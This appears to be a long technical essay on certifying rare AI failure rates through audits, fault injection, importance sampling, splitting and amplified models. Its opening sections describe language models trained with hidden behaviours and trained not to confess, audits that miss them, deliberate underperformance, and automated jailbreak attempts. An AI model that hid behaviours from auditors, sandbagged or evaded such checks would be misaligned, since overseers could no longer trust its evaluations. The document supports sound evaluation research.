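Researchers can plant a flaw in the model itself. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and record whether the auditors find it. The share of planted behaviours that the auditors find is the audit's coverage. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent holding hundreds of probing conversations with each model uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. If the ten were a random sample of hidden flaws, we could be 95% confident that the agent would miss no more than 61% of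 such flaws.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and praising everything that Anthropic's researchers showed the model while treating other people normally. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

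The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Success varied widely between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64.

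The agent's success also depended on how the researchers planted the flaw. It succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across all tools when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time when they had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training, and in that case it did worse with most tools than with conversation alone. Nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model.

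These studies support comparisons between auditing tools, at least on models like those tested. They also show that a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaws. Suppose that one new model in 100 has a hidden flaw (an invented figure) and that the audit misses 42% of flaws, as the best tool did. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is still about 0.4%, lower by a factor of only about 2.4. Stronger auditors may do better, but certifying very rare failures would require a factor of thousands. It would also require knowing what share of new models have such flaws, which no one has measured, and how often a flawed model causes harm.

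The scoring was also more generous than a real audit would be. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tests whether auditors can spot models that deliberately underperform, set stricter rules. To win clearly, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of deliberate underperformance to every model that was doing it, and no more than 50% to any model that wasn't. A developer who plans to act on an audit needs to know its false-alarm rate as well as its coverage, because an audit that flagged every model would have perfect coverage but be useless.

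### Why the miss rates of several safeguards do not multiply

Most developers use several safeguards. With two, the share of faults that gets past both is the share that the first misses multiplied by the share of those missed faults that the second also misses. Faults that the first misses are often the difficult ones, so the second may miss more of them than its overall miss rate suggests. For example, if each safeguard misses one fault in 1,000 overall, but the second misses one in ten of the faults that the first missed, then one fault in 10,000 gets past both. That is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

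Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, even when they work separately. Knight and Leveson showed this in an experiment published in 1986, in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six versions made no errors on the million test inputs, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. However, at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the errors had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

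Copies of one AI model have far more in common than those students did. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands its work to another, with a fixed program scoring both. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. If two such copies served as safeguards, each missing one fault in 1,000, and their errors overlapped to the same degree, about 0.95 faults in 1,000 would get past both, so the second copy would add almost no protection.

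Some of this overlap could arise because the second agent receives the first agent's mistakes. But the association was significantly weaker when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model explains part of it. Using a model from a different company made no further significant difference. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, and the failures it studied were not rare, so the 90% figure may not hold for one-in-a-million failures.

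Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests and found that those of more accurate models tended to match more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

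*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from hardware engineering to account for shared errors. The formula divides each model's failures into those with a common cause, which defeats all the models at once, and those that are independent. Suppose three models vote, each fails one time in 1,000, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause. Independent failures make two or more models fail together only about 2.4 times in a million, but the common cause adds 100 failures in a million, which more models would not reduce. The step that combines the answers can also fail, and the whole system can't fail less often than that step does.

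One study tested a majority vote of three models that read chemical hazard statements from web pages. On pages with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the other two made 7 in 69 and 30 in 70, and the vote made 1 in 70. The vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly improve on the best. It made somewhat fewer errors than it would have if the models erred independently, so shared errors are not inevitable. But the test used only nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model, and one substance accounted for all 7 of the second model's errors.

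A certifier who knows only each safeguard's separate miss rate cannot claim a combined miss rate below the lowest of them, because every fault that the best safeguard misses might also escape the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that fitting a statistical model of the dependence to support a stronger claim can mislead the certifier. If the model is wrong, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, and nothing in the results reveals the mistake. They instead measure how often agents fail together and calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. In a chain of four agents, adding four such measurements to the original ten raised the reliability they could certify from 25% to 41%. The method is sound, but these figures are far from a failure rate of one in a million.

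The most direct solution is to plant faults in the complete system and count those that pass every safeguard. This requires no assumption about how the safeguards' failures depend on each other. It can also take less work than it seems, because the second safeguard only has to examine what the first one missed. If the first safeguard misses 3,000 of 3 million planted faults and the second catches all 3,000, the share of faults that both miss is below one in a million at 95% confidence. For a coding agent, the hard part would be producing 3 million dangerous actions that differ as much as real ones do.

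## Making rare inputs common: importance sampling and splitting

Fault injection suits failures that begin with a fault the tester can plant and count, but many AI failures begin with an unusual input, such as an ambiguous request or a car that cuts in too closely. Importance sampling makes such inputs more common in the test and weights each failure to correct for the change. Splitting divides the path to a rare failure into a series of more common events, estimates the probability of each event given the previous one, and multiplies these probabilities.

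### Weighting a biased sample

As before, *P(x)* is the probability that input *x* arrives in normal use and *r(x)* the chance that it causes a failure. Let *Q(x)* be the probability that the tester draws it. Importance sampling then follows in three lines:

failure rate = sum of *P(x)r(x)*

= sum of *Q(x)* × [*P(x)*/*Q(x)*] × *r(x)*

≈ average of the weights *P(x)*/*Q(x)* over all test inputs, counting 0 for each input that causes no failure

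The second line multiplies and divides by *Q(x)*, which changes nothing as long as *Q(x)* is above zero wherever a failure can occur. The third line replaces the sum with an average over inputs the tester draws from *Q*.

In the earlier example, a type of prompt made up one in a million real queries but one in ten of the 10,000 test prompts. It produced 50 failures in the test, which gave an estimate of 5 failures per 100 million real queries. With 50 failures, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 14% of the estimate. Direct testing would need about a billion queries to produce as many failures.

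However, the tester cannot certify a failure rate close to that estimate. The other 9,000 or so test prompts caused no failures, but this shows only that ordinary queries fail less than about 0.03% of the time, which is more than 6,000 times the estimate. The estimate holds only if the tester can rule out failures on ordinary queries by a separate argument. This problem is general, because a distribution that makes some inputs more common has to make others rarer, and the failures might all be among the inputs that were made rarer. If the tester knows nothing about where failures lie, importance sampling can never give a better upper bound than direct testing.

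The method therefore depends on knowing, or learning, which inputs cause failures. If failure depends only on the input, the ideal *Q* would contain only failing inputs, in the proportions in which they arrive. Every trial would then fail with a weight equal to the failure rate, so one trial would be enough. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the failure rate, but the cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds. The tester draws a batch of inputs, picks out those that failed or came closest to failing, shifts *Q* towards inputs like them, and repeats. Testers usually restrict *Q* to a simple family of distributions, such as a single bell curve, which can cause serious errors.

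### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Splitting needs a risk score, a number that says how close the system came to failing even when it did not fail. For a car this could be the shortest time to collision during a drive. The tester sets a series of levels, each closer to failure than the last. Since the system has to pass every level in order to fail, the failure rate is a product:

failure rate = *P*(level 1) × *P*(level 2, given level 1) × … × *P*(failure, given the last level)

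If there are six factors and each is 0.1, the failure rate is 10⁻⁶. Running 1,000 trials per level takes 6,000 trials in total, and about 100 trials pass at each level. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the product is about 23% of its value. Direct testing would need about 18 million trials for the same precision.

The tester begins with 1,000 inputs from normal use and keeps the 100 with the highest risk scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level. The tester then copies these 100 inputs and changes each copy slightly at random, accepting or rejecting each change with a standard rule called Metropolis–Hastings. This keeps the new inputs in the same proportions as in normal use, except that any input scoring below the level is rejected. The highest-scoring tenth of the new inputs set the next level, and the tester repeats the process until the inputs cause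 failures.

Copies of the same survivor resemble one another, so the real error is larger than 23% unless the random changes are thorough. Errors in the six factors also compound. If each factor is estimated at 0.08 when its true value is 0.1, the product is only about a quarter of the true rate.

### When the sampler misses most of the failures

Both methods can produce badly wrong estimates without any warning in the results. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system that has one input, drawn from a standard bell curve, and fails when that input is too high or too low.

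Suppose the system fails when its input is above 5.2 or below −4.77. High values then cause one failure in 10 million trials and low values cause nine, for a total rate of one in a million. A tester who knows only about the high failures centres the test distribution on 5.2. About half the test inputs cause a failure, and after 10,000 trials the estimate is one in 10 million, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5%. The estimate is a tenth of the true rate, which lies far outside the interval.

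The weights are correct and the method is unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions would equal the true rate. But that average depends on test inputs below −4.77, which occur only about once in 10²³ draws and have weights large enough to make up for all the runs that missed them. No tester will ever see such an input, so more trials would only tighten the interval around the wrong value.

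Methods that search for failures automatically can fail in the same way. Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve on an example with two inputs and two separate regions of failure. It found only one region and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, while usually reporting a relative error below 5%. A mixture of two bell curves performed well, but the tester would have to know that one was not enough. Splitting underestimated the failure rate by 30% to 40% on the same problem.

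Splitting misses failures when the risk score does not change before they happen. A car's time to collision falls steadily as the car approaches a braking truck, but it may look normal until the software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow. If such errors cause 90% of the failures, the first level will probably discard most of the drives that lead to them, and the final estimate will again be about ten times too low.

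### Testing self-driving cars in simulation

Engineers have developed these methods furthest for self-driving cars, where a simulator can produce traffic of any kind. The input is the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles, and engineers estimate *P(x)* from recordings of real driving.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2017), Ding Zhao and colleagues studied a human driver cutting in front of an automated car. They used lane changes recorded in a large University of Michigan study to fit a statistical model of the speed of the car that cuts in, the gap it leaves and how fast the gap closes. They then used the cross-entropy method to make dangerous combinations common, and weighted the resulting conflicts, crashes and injuries to correct for the oversampling. They reported that 1,000 simulated miles contained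 as many challenging events as 2 million to 20 million ordinary miles, an acceleration factor of about 2,000 to 20,000. They checked the method's estimates against those from unaccelerated simulation of the same lane changes.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret camera images, on a simulated highway. The other cars followed driving policies that imitated recorded human drivers. Adaptive importance sampling was 2 to 20 times as efficient as unaccelerated simulation, a much smaller gain than Ding Zhao and colleagues had found. The gains are not directly comparable because the systems differed and because importance sampling usually saves more when the event is rarer.

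Long drives in heavy traffic pose a further problem because a crash may depend on many decisions by many vehicles. Almost all these decisions are harmless, so a learning program that looks for dangerous ones gets very little useful information. Shuo Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. Neural networks trained on this condensed record learned when a surrounding vehicle should make a hostile move and which move to make. The weights again correct for how rarely human drivers behave this way. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulation of ordinary traffic, and the team checked its estimates against that simulation. They also drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track,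 with virtual vehicles around it.

These checks show that the accelerated estimate agrees with what the same simulator would have produced without acceleration, but not that the simulator matches real roads. The weight of every failure contains *P(x)*, which comes from the traffic model. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as the modelled ones, the estimated crash rate from cutting in will be a third of the true rate, however many drives the tester simulates. The track tests used a real car but still simulated the traffic around it. A simulator may also omit whole causes of failure, such as glare on a wet road, and weighting cannot correct for causes that *P(x)* leaves out.

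Engineers could now check such predictions against road data from driverless services, at least for the more common crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and found significantly fewer injury crashes. That distance is about a fifth of the 275 million fatality-free miles needed to show that a system matches human drivers on deaths. If a simulator correctly predicts the rate of minor crashes, its predictions about fatal ones deserve more trust, but the two could still have different causes.

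### Enlarging the region of failure

Missing a region of failure always lowers the estimated failure rate, so one remedy is to make sure that any error raises it. Arief and colleagues take this approach in Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), which deliberately counts some safe inputs as failures to avoid counting any failure as safe.

The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if an input causes a failure, every input that is at least as extreme in all respects does too. Suppose a simulated car passes a test in which the vehicle 20 metres ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Under this assumption, it will also pass any test with gentler braking at a greater distance. Each passed test therefore rules out failure for all inputs that are milder in all respects, and the tester can treat every input not yet ruled out as a possible failure.

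The blocks together have a jagged edge, which makes sampling inefficient. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate safe inputs from failures, then adjusts the network's threshold until every input it classifies as safe lies inside the blocks proven safe. The remaining region contains all the true failures and has a smoother boundary than the blocks.

The second stage is importance sampling on this enlarged region. An optimization program searches the network's boundary for the most likely input in each part of the region, and the test distribution places a bell curve or similar distribution around each of these points. Because the program works on the network's equations instead of on random trials, it can show that the whole enlarged region is covered. The sampling then estimates the probability that an input falls in the enlarged region, which is at least as high as the true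 failure rate.

In the example with two inputs, Deep-PrAE began with samples from the same single bell curve that had underestimated the failure rate by half. Its upper and lower estimates still enclosed the true rate at every setting, including one where that rate was about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. It used 30,000 samples and identified two important points, whereas the jagged blocks alone produced 64. The upper estimate from the jagged blocks was also valid, but up to about 100 times higher than Deep-PrAE's. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that a weak network makes the bound looser but not wrong.

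Arief and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, the estimate will not fall below the true failure rate by more than a chosen percentage. Their proof shows how the number of samples needed grows as failures become rarer, but not how many samples are needed for a particular car. It assumes that the tester knows the input distribution, that extreme values are sufficiently rare in that distribution, and that a given input always has the same outcome.

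Monotonicity is the most doubtful assumption for AI systems. It is plausible for a simple controller that brakes harder as the gap to the car ahead shrinks. But a car controlled by a neural network might respond well to a sudden stop ahead, which triggers its emergency system, and badly to a gentler one, which doesn't. Assuming monotonicity, a tester would wrongly conclude from one safe test of the sudden stop that the gentler stop is safe too. For language models, the assumption has no clear meaning, because nobody has an ordering of prompts in which a more extreme prompt is always at least as dangerous.

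### Rare outputs from small language models

For a language model, the equivalent question is how often an input from a given distribution triggers a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in a setting simple enough that they knew the true probabilities. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Making rare outputs more common on a fixed input requires other methods.

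Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and random Spanish words. For each one, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs and recorded how often they output each token. They selected 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Direct sampling with that many runs would usually produce none of these tokens.

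Two of their methods use importance sampling, guided by gradients that measure how much a small change to the input would raise the model's score for the target token. The first method treats each position separately and makes tokens that raise the score more likely. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score. It can find combinations of tokens that produce the target, such as when the target appears only if the last two tokens match. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations matter more in larger models.

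Their other approach records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its output, and extrapolates from their distribution without searching for a triggering input. The better of two versions splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

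Importance sampling was more accurate on average than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. But importance sampling can estimate the rate of an output only if it finds inputs that produce that output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, although the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. A search could fail in the same way on a model with a secret trigger phrase.

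They also point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate how likely the method was to propose each input and how likely that input is in normal use. They had these probabilities because they drew each token independently from a known list. For real prompts, a tester would first need a model of what users type. The failure they tested for, outputting a single specified token, is also much simpler than an agent forming and carrying out a harmful plan.

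### Scoring estimates that are too high or too low

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same three models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting their estimates before scoring them, but they used a formula fitted to the known rates, so a tester who does not know the true rate cannot make the same adjustment.

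Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations instead. Their risk score is the target token's score minus that of its closest competitor, so the model produces the target when the risk score is above zero. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. It then moves a population of artificial activations towards the target, level by level, while the fitted distribution keeps them realistic. This largely avoids estimates of zero because activations, unlike text, can change smoothly.

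The results depend on how well the fitted distribution describes unobserved activations. Some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. Splitting gave estimates closer to the true rates on average than Wu and Hilton's recombination method, which tends to overestimate, but its estimates varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the method does not certify safety.

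Which method was better depended on the penalty for each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule with an adjustable parameter *α*. At 1.5 it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and above 1.5 it penalizes underestimates more. At 2 it is essentially the rule that Wu and Hilton used. A small added constant keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Without that constant, and adjusted so that the true rate itself doesn't matter, the formula gives these penalties:

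| Estimate | Penalty at *α* = 1.5 | Penalty at *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

At 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At 2, recombination did better than splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. The comparison is less certain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the rate used as ground truth has a standard error of about 48%.

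### When an overestimate is preferable

For a certificate, overestimating the failure rate is usually better than underestimating it. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model causes a disaster less than once in a million uses. An estimate ten times too high may lead to extra testing or a delayed release, but one ten times too low may allow the release of a model that fails ten times as often as the certificate permits.

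An assessor cannot rely on recombination to overestimate, however. It gave high estimates because the activations happened to violate its independence assumption in that direction, and the next model's activations may not. Deep-PrAE's estimate is high by construction as long as its assumptions hold, so an assessor can examine those assumptions one at a time.

Overestimates are also less useful for comparisons. If a method overstates one model's failure rate by a factor of 2 and another's by 20, it may rank them in the wrong order. An inflated estimate for an old version can make a new version look like a greater improvement than it is. A developer choosing which model to release or which failure to repair first would usually do better with the less biased method.

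### Jailbreaks in a simulated population of users

The direction of the error matters particularly for *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a splitting method that learns its own risk score. It is designed for problems where engineers cannot define closeness to failure in advance. The method converts examples of failures and normal behaviour into a neural network's internal representations, then scores new cases by how close they are to the failures.

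The first test of SCARCE estimated how often small changes to an image of a handwritten digit would make a classifier misread it. The true rate, measured with a million altered copies of each image, averaged about 0.4%. SCARCE's estimates also averaged about 0.4%, while a conventional splitting method with a handmade score gave almost 1%. This is good evidence for the learned scores, but failures at a rate of 0.4% are common enough to measure directly.

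Wang and colleagues then estimated the rate of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse. An attacking model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) repeatedly rewrote requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion. Another 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers, and its internal representations supplied the risk score. The data covered 2,016 harmful and benign requests, each with 20 turns of rewriting.

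The attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, depending on the turn. To make jailbreaks rare, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a small fraction of users were attackers and that everyone else caused essentially none. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, these success rates give between 5 and 25 jailbreaks per 100,000 turns. SCARCE's estimates differed from these reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so SCARCE's true error could be considerably larger than 2.6%.

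Failures are rare in this test mostly because the assumed share of attackers is small. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that are rare even among the most dangerous inputs, or about ordinary users who trigger a harmful answer by accident. SCARCE also has to correct its risk score using labelled examples, because a high score does not always mean a jailbreak. The original correction gave an error of about 42% on another kind of attack. Refitting it reduced the error to 2.9%, but that requires labelled examples of the new attack, which a tester of very rare failures may not have.

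SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that limits how far it overestimates the failure rate, but underestimates matter more for a certificate. If each level's estimate is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is less than 20 times the true rate. An estimate of one in a million would therefore mean that the true rate is probably above one in 20 million. The guarantee puts no upper limit on the true rate, which could be one in 1,000 if the risk score had missed the main cause of failure.

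### Arithmetic errors and the search for five nines

Tests of larger models can also use importance sampling directly if the tester has a complete list of inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, made such lists from nine templates, each a school mathematics problem with its names and numbers left blank. Each template gave about 100,000 equally likely problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

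They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times and failed if the majority answer was wrong. Voting removes many random errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated on particular values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another, Gemini repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. Kim and colleagues used ten rounds of the cross-entropy method to find such values and make them common. They also drew between 10% and 50% of the test problems from the original distribution, a precaution called defensive sampling. This prevents any failure from having an extremely large weight and gives the test some chance of detecting failures the search missed.

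Failures outside the concentrated group limit what this can achieve. If 82% of failures become common in the test but the other 18% stay as rare as before, the tester still needs at least 18% of the original number of trials to measure the total equally well. The saving cannot exceed a factor of about 5.6. The measured savings for the three most striking cases were:

| Model | Value in the problem | Share of failures | Greatest saving if the rest stay rare | Largest measured saving |
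|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water | 86% | 7.1 times | 6.9 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | The fraction 2/7 | 82% | 5.6 times | 5.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | 5.3 times | 156 times |

The two smaller savings are close to the limit, but Gemini's exceeds it, so the sampler probably also found a pattern in the remaining failures. For every other pair of model and template, the saving was at most a factor of about 17, and for several there was almost none. Savings were smallest where failures were more common and more evenly spread. Certifying a rate of one in a million with 10,000 trials would need a saving of a factor of about 300.

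On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three would look almost perfect in a short test, yet Qwen fails about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. Even the lowest rate is 25 times the five-nines limit. Some other model and template pairs had no failures in a million trials, which puts their failure rate below about 5 in a million at 99% confidence. That bound comes from direct testing. Kim and colleagues left these pairs out of their importance sampling results because the sampler had too few failures to learn from.

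They checked their intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times and comparing the results with a reference rate from a large store of saved answers. They reported the settings in which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained that rate. This is a stricter check than most studies make, but a tester facing a truly rare failure has no such reference and so could not tell which settings to trust.

### Choosing tasks for the coding agent

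The developer of the coding agent wants to show that it fails in fewer than one task in 100,000. Direct testing would take about 520,000 ordinary tasks without a confirmed failure. The developer could use past incidents to choose which tasks to sample more often, such as those that involve a production database. But unless the developer can rule out serious failures in the other tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate will be no lower than direct testing would give.

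The developer may be able to rule them out by restricting what the agent can do. Suppose 2% of tasks need credentials for systems where the agent could cause serious harm, and an ordinary program, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, withholds those credentials in all other tasks. The agent then meets the target if it fails in fewer than one in 2,000 of the tasks with credentials. About 10,400 such tasks without a confirmed failure would support a rate that low, which reduces the number of test tasks needed by a factor of 50.

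The factor depends on the share of tasks with credentials, so the developer should monitor that share after release. If it rises from 2% to 6%, the same test supports only a rate of three in 100,000. The test also cannot reveal a flaw in the program that withholds the credentials, because it includes none of the tasks in which such a flaw would matter. The engineers would have to examine that program separately.

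## Making rare outputs common: amplified language models

When a model fails by chance on ordinary inputs, choosing unusual ones does not help, so the tester has to make the model itself fail more often. One way is to sample from a version of the model altered to fail often, then use those samples to estimate the deployed version's failure rate. This is the closest counterpart of accelerated ageing for language models, with the strength of the alteration corresponding to the temperature of the oven.

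There are two ways to estimate the deployed model's failure rate from the altered model's outputs. Reweighting, a form of importance sampling, weights each output by how likely the deployed model was to produce it relative to the altered model. Extrapolation measures how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration weakens and extends that trend to the deployed model, much as engineers use failure rates at high temperatures to predict the rate at normal temperature. Most experiments so far used a fixed prompt or a small set of prompts, so a claim about normal use would also need a representative sample of real prompts.

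### Reweighting the answers of an altered model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so a tester with access to both the deployed model and the altered one can calculate how likely each was to give any particular answer. The weight of a failure is its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the altered model. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the weights of those 100 average 1/2,000. The estimated failure rate of the deployed model is then 1/5 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the deployed model would have only about a 5% chance of including a failure.

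Direct sampling had required 10,000 answers per request to show that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer at least once to 74% of harmful requests. To measure such risks with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of five open models so that the models refused less often.

A stronger alteration makes harmful answers more common, but the altered model's answers also resemble the deployed model's less, so the weights become more uneven. Small differences compound over a long answer. If the altered model is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens, it is about 17,000 times as likely to give the whole answer. A few answers with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by blending the altered model's probabilities with the deployed model's, and by having the deployed model finish answers the altered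 model has begun. Tokens written after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they do not affect the weight. The researchers chose the settings by searching on 10% of the requests, then used those settings for all of them.

The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. In these tests, the advantage over direct sampling was greatest when failures were rarest.

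Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to find risky wordings. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, picked the rewording with the highest estimated risk, and sampled 100 answers to it directly. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests.

Estimates far below one in 10,000 have much weaker support. The direct comparison used 10,000 answers per request, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about one failure. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce only about ten, and ten failures are compatible with true rates from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated a failure rate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. No practical amount of direct sampling could confirm either estimate.

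Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the highest risk among queries they had not tested. If a share *F* of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. For example, if 1% of queries have a risk above one in ten, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include at least one of them. They tried this on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to forecast the risks of the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate.

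This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, but Angell and colleagues took *F* directly from the tested queries instead of fitting a distribution to the highest risks. As a result, if no tested query exceeds the threshold, *F* is 1 and the forecast is zero, no matter how many new queries arrive.

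### Fitting a line through several strengths

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed measuring the failure rate at several strengths of alteration and fitting a line, much as an engineer tests components at several temperatures. Each strength is a different blend of the deployed model's logits with those of a less safe variant. Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each next token. Reichherzer and colleagues, who later built on this method, call it logit path extrapolation.

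Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a roughly straight line as the deployed model's share of the blend increased. This held only while the rate was below about 50%, since the line has to flatten as the rate approaches 100%. If blends containing 60%, 70% and 80% of the deployed model failed 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line to the deployed model alone would give a failure rate of one in 100,000.

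They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful prompts that the model had refused 100 times in a row. They also had 100,000 direct answers to each prompt, which showed whether the model ever complied. The extrapolated rates matched direct sampling at separating prompts with at least one harmful answer from those with none, using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. The method also did better than importance sampling, but the comparison used only a simple version of importance sampling that drew every answer from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

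The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts by risk, which is easier than measuring the risk. A method that underestimated every failure rate by a factor of ten would rank the prompts equally well, but basing a certificate on it would be dangerous.

The straight line is also only a pattern that testers have observed, like the inverse power law for insulation, and no underlying law guarantees it. Blending moves the log-odds between any two candidate tokens in a straight line by construction, but as Reichherzer and colleagues point out, the failure rate of whole answers need not do the same. The pattern could break down between the last measured blend and the deployed model.

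One researcher replied to the proposal with an example of how the method could miss failures. Suppose the deployed model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. The less safe variant says "numbskull" frequently but "buffoon" almost never. Blending in more of the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation gives a rate of one in a million when the true total is 11 in a million. Hardware engineers face the same problem when a component has a second failure mechanism that heat barely speeds up.

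The same researcher suggested capping how many times more likely any token can be under the blend than under the deployed model. The product of these caps then limits how much the blend can amplify any failure. If that limit is 1,000 and the blend fails 10% of the time, the deployed model's failure rate must be at least 1 in 10,000 answers. This guarantee doesn't require a straight-line relationship, but it only gives a lower bound on the failure rate, so it could refute a certificate but not support one.

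### One amplified batch, step by step

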